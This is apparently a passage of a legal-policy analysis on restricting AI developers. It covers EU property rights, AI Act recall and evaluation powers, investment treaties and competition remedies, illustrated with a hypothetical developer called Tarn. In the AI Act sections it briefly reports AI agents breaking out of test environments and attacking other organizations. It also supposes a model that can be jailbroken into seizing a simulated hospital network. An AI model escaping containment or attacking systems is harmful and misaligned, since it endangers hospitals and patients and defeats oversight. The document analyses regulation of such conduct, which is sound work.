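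The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. Article 17 protects lawfully acquired possessions and requires fair compensation, paid in good time, when the state deprives someone of them. Article 16 recognizes the freedom to conduct a business, which the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention. Article 52 permits limits on both rights if they are provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are proportionate. It also requires Charter rights to be read in line with the matching Convention rights, so EU judges follow the European Court of Human Rights' case law on property.

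The EU itself hasn't joined the Convention. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Tarn to withdraw a model, Tarn would rely on the Charter in the EU's own courts in Luxembourg.

Tarn would first have to show that it had lost something the guarantees protect. Its chips are plainly possessions. Its weights probably are too, because they have economic value and EU law gives the holder of a trade secret remedies against theft. But the EU's trade secrets directive doesn't create an exclusive right, so the Commission could dispute that the weights are possessions. The European Court of Justice held in a 1994 case about banana importers that market share is not property, so Tarn would have to rely mainly on Article 16 to challenge a loss of customers. Courts let legislatures limit Article 16 rights quite freely.

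### Deprivation or control

If the Commission transferred Tarn's weights to a public laboratory for the laboratory's own use, it would deprive Tarn of property. The Strasbourg court normally expects a payment reasonably related to the property's value in such cases, and allows a transfer without payment only in exceptional circumstances. Barring Tarn from offering the model to the public would instead control how Tarn uses its property, and the lack of payment would be one factor in the balance.

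A restriction can force a business to close and still count as control of use. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), officials revoked a restaurant's license to serve alcohol, and the restaurant closed. The Strasbourg court treated the revocation as control of use and found no violation of the right to property, although it recognized that the company had suffered a heavy loss.

An order to delete the weights is harder to classify, as it was under US law. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), English magistrates ordered the destruction of copies of a schoolbook they had found obscene. The Strasbourg court accepted that this permanently deprived the publisher of the copies, but upheld the order under the state's power to control the use of property, because European legal systems commonly allow the destruction of things that a court has lawfully found illicit and dangerous. That reasoning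 would help a government that deleted Tarn's weights after a proper finding of danger, but much less if officials only suspected a danger.

### Proportionality step by step

European courts vary the order and the wording, but a regulator can prepare for either court by working through five questions:

1. Does a clear law authorize the limit?
2. Does the limit pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
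3. Is it suitable, meaning that it actually contributes to that aim?
4. Is it necessary, or would something less restrictive work about as well?
5. Does it strike a fair balance between the public's gain and the owner's loss?

The fourth question is usually the most decisive. Suppose Tarn's model answers requests for malicious code, and a filter would stop 99 percent of those answers. The regulator can't reject the filter merely because a full shutdown would stop all of them. It has to explain why the remaining 1 percent is too dangerous, which is easy if one answer could disable a hospital and hard if the answers contain only simple spam programs.

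Under the fifth question, a court considers how large the loss is, how long it lasts, whether the owner could have foreseen it, whether they had a chance to respond, and whether they received compensation. Compensation can therefore justify a limit that would otherwise burden one company too heavily.

EU courts give regulators some latitude in complex technical assessments and mostly look for manifest errors. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), they upheld a ban on one antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists hadn't proved that its use would make human infections harder to treat. The judges held that EU institutions may act before a risk is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A test in which Tarn's model broke into a copy of a hospital network would meet that standard, but a survey of how worried experts feel probably wouldn't.

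### Booker Aquaculture and a model recall

The closest EU precedent for a recall concerns outbreaks of disease at fish farms. In August 1994, officials confirmed an outbreak of a viral disease at a turbot farm on the Scottish island of Gigha. They ordered the farm to destroy the fish that were too small to sell and to slaughter the larger ones immediately, though the larger ones could be sold if they showed no signs of disease. Another company, Hydro Seafood, received similar orders at its salmon farms in 1998 and put its losses at £14 million. The government refused to compensate either company.

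In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the European Court of Justice found that orders to destroy or slaughter fish at infected farms did not breach the right to property. The court asked whether the orders served a general interest and whether, without compensation, they were a "disproportionate and intolerable interference" that impaired the very substance of the right. It reasoned that the measures were urgent, that the companies kept their farms and could restock them sooner once the infected fish were gone, and that disease is a known risk of raising livestock. It also found that the losses were smaller than they looked, because visibly sick fish have no market value and nobody could say what the others would have been worth later. A legislature may choose to compensate farmers, but EU law contains no general principle that it always must.

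*No automatic compensation for fish farmers* (2003), the European Court of Justice's press release, notes that the ruling also covers the national measures. This matters because Britain had gone further on Gigha than EU law required. For the turbot disease, the EU directive let officials allow farmers to fatten fish to a sellable size before slaughter. Britain instead applied the stricter regime that the EU reserved for diseases not yet established in the EU. So a government can sometimes choose the more cautious of two reasonable responses without compensating owners for the difference.

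Most of this reasoning also applies to a recall of Tarn's model. A recall is urgent if criminals are already using the model. Tarn keeps its chips, staff and older models, as the farmers kept their farms. A frontier developer also knows that a model may turn out to be dangerous. A recall is milder than slaughter because Tarn keeps the weights and can sell the model again once it is safe.

The comparison is weaker on value, evidence and replacement. A model that can attack hospitals may be worth $5 billion because most customers use it for something else, whereas a sick turbot is worthless. Experts may disagree about whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, while a laboratory can confirm that a fish has a virus. Tarn might also have to spend $1 billion on a replacement that has the same flaw, but a fish farmer can buy young fish.

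The Court also decided the case before the Charter became binding in 2009. Tarn could argue that Article 17 now makes payment a condition of any deprivation, including permanent deletion. The Commission would reply that most restrictions are not deprivations. In a recent case about a Latvian nature reserve, the Court held that a ban on planting cranberries did not trigger Article 17's duty to compensate, because it did not intolerably infringe the landowner's rights (Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice interprets concept of compensation payments under Natura 2000*). The Commission's argument works for a recall but less well for deletion, because the landowner in the Latvian case kept its land.

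### Sky Österreich and mandated access

In the second case, a company had to share valuable footage almost for free. In August 2009, the pay-television company Sky bought exclusive rights to show certain Europa League football matches in Austria. An EU directive let other broadcasters use short extracts in news programs, normally no more than 90 seconds long, and limited Sky's charge to the extra cost of providing access. Sky had been charging the public broadcaster ORF €700 a minute. The Austrian regulator decided that ORF owed nothing, because its use of Sky's satellite signal cost Sky nothing extra, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains.

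In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the European Court of Justice upheld the rule. According to Courthouse News, the Court accepted that exclusive rights have asset value and are more than a commercial opportunity. But the directive had been in force since December 2007, twenty months before Sky bought the rights, so Sky had never acquired a right to keep news broadcasters out. The Court therefore tested the rule against the freedom to conduct a business instead of the right to property, according to an article abstract on European Sources Online.

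The judges considered making ORF pay part of what Sky had spent on the rights, which would have restricted Sky less, but rejected this option because some broadcasters might then be unable to afford news coverage. They also stressed that the extracts were short, that news programs had to identify their source, and that Sky could still sell its full broadcasts. They concluded that the public's freedom to receive information outweighed Sky's interest in a higher price.

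The most useful lesson for mandated access is that a developer has a weaker property claim when the rule predates its investment. If a legislature adopts an access rule before Tarn trains its next model, Tarn invests subject to that rule and has a weak claim under Article 17. If the rule also covers models that Tarn finished earlier, Tarn can argue that it invested before the rule existed.

How far the lesson about price applies depends on how much access the rule requires. Say an answer costs Tarn 0.4 cents to produce and sells for 1 cent. If safety researchers send 10 million queries a year at cost, Tarn gives up $60,000 of profit, which is as trivial as ORF's extracts were to Sky. But if rivals could resell the model on the same terms and took a quarter of Tarn's $12 billion in sales, Tarn would give up 60 percent of $3 billion, or $1.8 billion a year. ORF didn't show whole matches in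 competition with Sky, and nobody could build a rival league from 90 seconds of football, but a rival with bulk access to Tarn's model could distill it into a competing one.

In *Sky*, media freedom also weighed in favour of the restriction. Access for journalists or independent researchers has a similar justification. A rule that mainly helps Tarn's competitors would need a different justification, such as those provided by EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act.

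### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

Even a proportionate recall needs a legal basis, and the EU is better prepared to provide one than the US Commerce Department was in June 2026. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

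The European Commission can begin by asking Tarn for documents. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's text, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether Tarn complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, in the same text, lets it request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code."

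The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that Tarn gives its own employees. The Commission can also make Tarn switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This protects the test's integrity but makes it harder for Tarn to notice if someone copies the weights. Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so Tarn could object to handing over the weights if querying the model would answer the evaluators' question.

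The Commission can then request three kinds of measures, which *Article 93* in the European Commission's text lists as complying with the Act, mitigating a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

The Commission may demand mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provision on recalls doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably use proportionality to fill this gap, since it makes little sense to require stronger evidence for a new filter than for a complete recall.

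The Commission also requests a recall rather than carrying it out itself. If Tarn refused, it would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For Tarn the maximum is $360 million. A company that expected to lose more than that from a long recall might be tempted to refuse and pay the fine, although the Commission could open further proceedings.

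In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Tarn might argue that this exceeds the Commission's authority. The regulation is based on articles of the Act that concern arrangements for evaluations and fines, and the Act itself provides only for requesting a withdrawal. No court has decided the point, but the Commission would face less legal risk if it relied on Article 93 whenever it had time.

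All of this exposes secrets, so the Act imposes a duty of confidentiality. *Article 78*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code, except in cases such as legitimate whistleblowing. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences. The public gets a summary of the training data, businesses that build on the model get more, and the authorities can see the rest in confidence. Musser recommends a similar separation to American regulators.

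In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission may disclose a claimed secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the owner a week to object and, if the owner objects, at least another week before disclosure. A developer that receives preliminary findings against it gets at least 21 days to reply.

### How the Commission has used these powers

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the first of them. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to August 24, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to August 29. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had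 not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations, where these incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in November that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

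Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the Commission to go as far as market removal if necessary.

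Any formal case would raise the question of whether the Act applies, because the agents escaped during testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is sensible policy but a strained reading of the law, since losing control of a product doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower theory, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment.

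### Working a recall through the test

Suppose the AI Office evaluates Tarn's model after two European hospitals report attacks. In its tests, the model takes control of a simulated hospital network in 40 of 100 attempts, and a simple jailbreak defeats the safeguards. The Commission asks Tarn to take the model off the EU market until an outside laboratory confirms a fix, and promises to review the measure every 30 days.

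Article 93 provides the legal basis, because the model is on the market and the Commission has evaluated it. Protecting patients is a legitimate aim.

Suitability is less obvious. Tarn can block European accounts, but an attacker outside Europe can still use the model against a European hospital, and an attacker in Paris can disguise their location. To be suitable, though, the recall only has to contribute to safety, and it would probably stop some attacks and push Tarn to fix the flaw. If Tarn had already published the weights, a recall would do very little, and the Commission would do better to warn hospitals and help them repair their networks.

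The Commission has to compare the recall with lesser measures to show that it is necessary. Tarn offers to block all cybersecurity requests and verify the identity of business customers. If the jailbreak also defeats the new block, the Commission can refuse the offer. If the block holds in 10,000 test attempts, the Commission should make Tarn's offer binding and let it keep selling the model for everything else.

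If the block fails and the recall lasts two months, Tarn loses $500 million in European sales. After the cost of serving customers, the lost profit is $300 million, or 0.6 percent of the company's $50 billion value. Tarn keeps the weights, can sell the model elsewhere, and controls how quickly the recall ends. It loses only money, whereas the harm to hospitals could be irreversible. The Commission should therefore win without paying compensation.

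The Commission could lose if it changed a few details. If it acted on one newspaper report, ignored Tarn's offer and set no date for review, the recall would probably fail the necessity test, and the lack of a hearing would be a separate ground for annulment. If it required Tarn to delete every copy of the weights, it would have to explain why keeping them offline wasn't enough. Tarn could challenge any of these decisions in the EU courts. *Recital 169*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, confirms that judges may review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The recall would normally stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

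A US court would probably also deny Tarn compensation for a two-month recall, but the two systems differ in harder cases. A takings claim would normally get Tarn only money, while in Europe Tarn could use its property and business rights to have an excessive recall annulled, even if the Commission offered to pay for it. A European court would also be more willing to uphold a heavy restriction because it came with a small payment or a transition period, whereas an American court that finds a taking must award just compensation. A regulator that wants an order upheld in both places should record which milder measures it considered and why it rejected them, because European judges will ask for that record even though the Takings Clause doesn't require it.

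### Claims under investment treaties

A foreign investor may also be able to challenge a restriction under an investment treaty. Many states have signed treaties that let an investor from one signatory bring a claim against another before international arbitrators. Most of these treaties require compensation for indirect expropriation, where a state leaves the owner with title but takes away substantially all of the investment's value.

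*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) shows how hard it is to win such a claim against a genuine safety rule. Uruguay allowed only one variety of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris, which had to withdraw seven of its thirteen varieties, sought about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim because the business kept much of its value and because Uruguay had used its police power in good faith, without discrimination, to protect public health. They also held that a trademark lets its owner stop others from using the mark but doesn't guarantee that the owner can use it. Tarn would face the same argument about trade secrets.

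One arbitrator dissented in part. He thought the rule of one variety per brand was arbitrary because Uruguay had adopted it with little evidence, and so breached the treaty's separate promise of fair treatment. An AI regulator that acts on little evidence could be vulnerable to the same claim even if it has expropriated nothing.

Tarn would first have to find a treaty that covers it. The United States has no general investment treaty with the EU, but it has older ones with several member states, including Poland. If Tarn took the Commission's recall to arbitration, Poland would answer that it hadn't made the decision. Two months of lost sales would also fall far short of expropriation. Tarn would have a better case if Polish officials permanently closed its new data center near Warsaw and let a local rival run an identical one.

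Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against. Uruguay won, but the case took six years, and the arbitrators made Philip Morris pay only $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs. Some newer treaties reduce this risk by providing that nondiscriminatory rules to protect health or safety are indirect expropriation only in rare cases, such as when a rule's effect is manifestly excessive for its purpose.

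## Using competition law to open access or split companies

Competition law can limit what a company does with its property even if its model is safe. In the United States, a company may keep a monopoly it won by selling a better product, but it breaks the law if it wins or keeps one by shutting rivals out. EU law likewise allows a company to dominate a market but not to abuse that position. Authorities in both places can also stop a merger before it harms competition.

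To use these powers, an authority has to define a market, show that the company has power in that market (or would gain it through the merger), and identify what the company is doing to harm competition. A general claim that the company is "too powerful in AI" does not meet these requirements.

### Chips, cloud, models and distribution

Authorities usually define a market by asking where customers would go if a price rose slightly. Say Tarn charges 1 cent for an answer that costs it 0.4 cents to produce. A 5 percent price rise would increase its profit per answer from 0.6 to 0.65 cents, so the rise would be profitable unless Tarn lost more than 7.7 percent of its sales. If 20 percent of its customers would switch to two rival models, those models belong in the same market as Tarn's. The authority then repeats the test for all three models together, and keeps adding products until most customers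 would pay the higher price.

US courts seldom find monopoly power when a company has less than half of its market, and EU courts presume dominance at about that share. By this measure, the market for models looks competitive. SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion, hoping to match rival coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google (Fortune, 2026). Cursor's users can choose among several companies' models, and businesses that use a model through an API can often switch to another without much work.

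The markets for two inputs to AI, chips and cloud computing, are concentrated. Nvidia controls an estimated 85 to 95 percent of the market for data center GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns*. That figure probably overstates Nvidia's power somewhat, because it leaves out AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as the ones Google designs with Broadcom. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British cloud computing market and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers in a year.

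The companies also invest in and supply one another. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2026 that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data center capacity (Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch), although SpaceX's Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude.

Developers can compete hard for customers even while most of them depend on the same few suppliers. A competition authority therefore has to act at the level of the supply chain where companies hold market power. If Tarn had to share its model with rivals, for example, those rivals would still pay Nvidia's prices for chips.

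### When a US company must deal with a rival

Under US law, even a monopolist can normally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). Ski Co. owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. Ski Co. ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against Ski Co., which had offered no convincing business reason for turning down profitable sales.

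The Court narrowed that exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to let competitors use its local network, and Verizon had filled their orders badly. The Court held that this did not also violate antitrust law, and placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its conduct did not suggest that it was giving up profits to hurt them. The Court also worried that forced sharing would weaken the incentive to build networks, require judges to set prices, and help competitors collude.

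Lower courts have used a separate rule for an essential facility, which is an asset that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. The federal appeals court in Chicago set out the test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T had refused to connect MCI's long-distance service to its local telephone networks. A rival has to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
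2. The rival can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the rival its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's local wires met the test for an essential facility, because nobody was going to lay a second wire to every house. A frontier model is much easier to duplicate, at least for a company with a billion dollars, and several companies have built one. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said it had never recognized the essential facility doctrine and declined to either adopt or reject it. The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. A US official who wants rivals to have access to a model will therefore probably need a new statute.

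### When an EU company must deal with a rival

The European Court of Justice was almost as strict in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of *Der Standard*, a small Austrian newspaper, wanted a larger competitor to carry its papers in the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The Court said that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. *Der Standard* could use the mail, shops and kiosks. To rule out a scheme of its own as a substitute, it had to show that a second scheme would be uneconomic even for a publisher as big as its rival, not just for a small one. By the same reasoning, a startup can't demand access to Tarn's model just because it can't afford to build its own.

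The EU's General Court relaxed these conditions in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had withheld information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows, which ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. The court upheld an order to disclose the information and a fine of €497 million. It found it sufficient that the refusal threatened effective competition, even if a few rivals survived in small niches, and held back technical development at customers' expense.

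The European Court of Justice went further in the *Android Auto* case of February 2025. The Italian company Enel X had an app for finding and booking electric car chargers. Google wouldn't make the app work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard, and Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million. The Court held that Enel X didn't need to prove that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could refuse if supporting the app was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise it had to do the work within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price for it.

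*Android Auto* matters for AI because a model's API is also a product for outside developers. If Tarn were dominant and sold API access to hundreds of companies, it would find it harder to refuse another company. If it used the model only inside its own products, the stricter *Bronner* conditions would probably apply. This difference gives a dominant developer a reason never to open an API, which would leave its competitors worse off.

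### The Digital Markets Act

Abuse cases take years, so the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers". The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it either earns at least €7.5 billion a year in Europe or is worth at least €75 billion, and also runs a type of service listed in the Act with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Tarn earns about $3 billion in Europe and is worth $50 billion, so it would not meet the financial test. The Commission could still designate it a gatekeeper after an investigation.

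The list of services includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models themselves. A chatbot could qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and the duties can apply to a model that a gatekeeper builds into a service the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It also asked whether chatbot companies may receive the search data that Google must share.

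The thresholds suit cloud computing badly because a few thousand business customers can spend enormous sums. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even if they miss the thresholds, and aimed to finish in about a year. Designation would help Tarn's rivals only modestly, because the Act requires gatekeepers to let customers move their data and switch providers but doesn't require them to rent scarce chips to everyone who asks.

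The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that ignores its duties up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. If the gatekeeper does so systematically, the Commission can order it to sell part of its business or temporarily bar it from buying other companies.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and wouldn't give it any future ones. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them by distilling OpenAI's models.

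OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Its coding product, Codex, competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. Other developers have made similar decisions. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that in 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly considering buying, and later revoked OpenAI's own access.

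In a US court, Cursor's best argument would have come from *Aspen*, because OpenAI had supplied Cursor voluntarily for nearly four years and was giving up revenue by stopping. But OpenAI would have had a much better explanation than Ski Co., since xAI had already used OpenAI's models to train a competitor. Cursor would probably have lost before the court considered that explanation, because it would have had to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of its user traffic (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). That figure covers one customer's use, not OpenAI's market share, but it makes it very hard to call the models essential. Cursor's users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

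Cursor would have been better off under EU law on one point. OpenAI built its API for outside companies, so under *Android Auto* Cursor might not have had to show that access was indispensable. Cursor would still have had to prove that OpenAI was dominant. OpenAI could then have tried to justify the refusal, and a court might have asked whether stricter contract terms, monitoring and a right to suspend the account would have protected OpenAI well enough.

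The companies settled on something like that. OpenAI extended access on November 12, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that the deal also gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, the newer GPT-6 models. Neither company published the terms. The deal shows why courts hesitate to order access, since a judge would have had trouble designing it, though a smaller customer than SpaceX might not have got one.

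### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

The best evidence on forced sharing comes from a 1956 settlement. The US government sued the Bell telephone system in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment, and wanted it to give up its manufacturer, Western Electric. Under the settlement, Bell kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications and to license all its existing patents without royalties. There were 7,820 of these patents, including those on the transistor.

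In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the decree's effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, a rough sign that an inventor built on the earlier work. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same technology class and year that had received the same number of citations before the decree. Over the next five years, citations to Bell's patents rose about 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

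Watzinger and his co-authors found no increase in telecommunications innovation. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an outsider with a better telephone switch had hardly anyone to sell it to. The researchers conclude that free licenses without a structural remedy don't help much in a market the monopolist still closes off. Similarly, if Tarn had to share a model but its cloud partner still decided who got chips, the order might lead to new medical or engineering software but not to a serious rival to Tarn.

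The comparison has limits. A patent already describes its invention to the public, so the decree let companies use Bell's inventions but didn't reveal any secrets. Bell had also already done the research behind its pre-1956 patents. A developer that expects to have to share its next model may decide not to build it, and a study of existing patents can't measure that effect.

### The Google search order

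The most important recent order requires Google to share data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but imposed a six-year ban on exclusive contracts. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index, some data on how users interact with results and, for a limited time, search results they can show their own customers.

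AI companies could be among those competitors. An OpenAI executive testified that Google had turned down a request to use its search technology in ChatGPT. Mehta thought that new chatbots had made the search market more competitive since the government sued, which was one reason he chose a fairly modest remedy.

The order requires less of Google than the government wanted. Google doesn't have to reveal its ranking algorithms, and competitors get a single snapshot of the index, which will go out of date. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February because they wanted more. The D.C. Circuit could tighten or loosen the order, so a legislator should be careful about copying it before the court rules.

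### Separating clouds from models

A company that competes with its own customers has an ongoing incentive to treat them badly, and a court can't watch every transaction. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2023), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose removing that incentive through structural separation, which would bar a company from owning businesses at two specified layers of the AI supply chain. The layers run from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman would also apply rules from railroad and telephone law, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

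Congress did this to railroads in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Courts can also separate companies case by case. The chemical company du Pont once owned 23 percent of General Motors, to which it sold paint and fabrics. The Supreme Court found in 1957 that this stake threatened competition and in 1961 required du Pont to sell it. Tarn's cloud company owns 15 percent of Tarn. If the cloud company gave Tarn chips that it denied to Tarn's rivals, an authority could ask a court to make it sell its stake.

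Opponents reply that integration often makes products cheaper. Suppose a unit of compute costs $20 to provide and an AI service needs one unit. At a price of $P, customers buy 100 − P units. One company that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging $60, and sells 40 units. If two separate monopolies own them, the cloud company charges the developer $60, the developer charges customers $80, and customers buy only 20 units. Each company adds its own markup, so customers pay more and the two companies together earn $1,200 instead of $1,600.

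This objection is weaker if clouds compete with each other, because then none of them can charge $60 for something that costs $20. The companies can also avoid the extra markup by agreeing on a fixed fee plus compute at cost. Other benefits of integration are harder to replace by contract. Google designs its chips and its models to suit each other, and an engineer who can change both will probably find savings that two separate companies would miss.

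Separation could also reduce investment. Chip and cloud companies have paid for much of the industry's growth, and a strict rule would make Nvidia sell nearly $50 billion of stakes in its own customers. Pension funds or banks might provide some of that money instead, but charge more for it. A narrower rule could let a supplier keep a small stake in a developer without votes, board seats or privileged information. This would preserve more investment, but the supplier would still earn more when the developer did well.

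### A public cloud

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a public option, computing capacity that the government owns and offers alongside private clouds. It would take nothing from private owners. If the government charged universities and startups close to cost, private clouds might have to lower their own prices to keep those customers.

The US government could start building a public cloud without new legislation, according to Dodge (2024) in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*. The president could declare chips essential to national defense, then use the Act to buy them and to put the government's orders ahead of other buyers'. Purchases above $50 million normally need Congress's approval, though presidents often waive that requirement. This assumes that Congress has kept the Act in force past September 2026.

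Money is the larger problem. Congress gave the Act's fund $588 million in fiscal year 2024. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy 19,600 chips, about as many as Tarn owns, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A cloud of that size could support many academic projects but would put little competitive pressure on Amazon. Its chips would also come from Nvidia, and giving its orders priority could make a hospital or a startup wait longer for theirs. Dodge accepts that the purchases could displace other important uses in the short term.

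### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger review lets an authority act before a company has abused its market power. A US court can block a merger that may substantially lessen competition, and the European Commission can prohibit one that would significantly impede competition. This limits property rights only lightly, because if an authority blocks a deal, the buyer keeps its money and the sellers keep their shares.

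In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The concern is that Nvidia could use the site to protect its chip business. The merger wouldn't remove a direct competitor, because the two companies sell different things.

According to unnamed sources in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Justice Department antitrust officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over one of the main ways developers get AI models. They would need to show that Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm rivals and would profit from doing so. For example, Nvidia could make models slightly harder to run on other companies' chips. If this drove away users worth $20 million a year but led Nvidia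 to sell 10,000 more chips at a profit of $15,000 each, the $150 million gain would exceed the loss. The estimate depends on how many users would leave, and many could, because model files are easy to copy to another site.

Nvidia could also learn a lot about competitors. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that the deal would let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download.

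Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and not to require its own chips. An authority could turn this promise into a binding commitment with an outside monitor, equal technical support for rival chips, and a ban on sharing Hugging Face's usage data with Nvidia's sales staff. That might be enough, but "open" is vague. Nvidia could keep its promise and still make its own chips the default or release new features for them first, so the commitment should cover rankings, defaults and the timing of releases.

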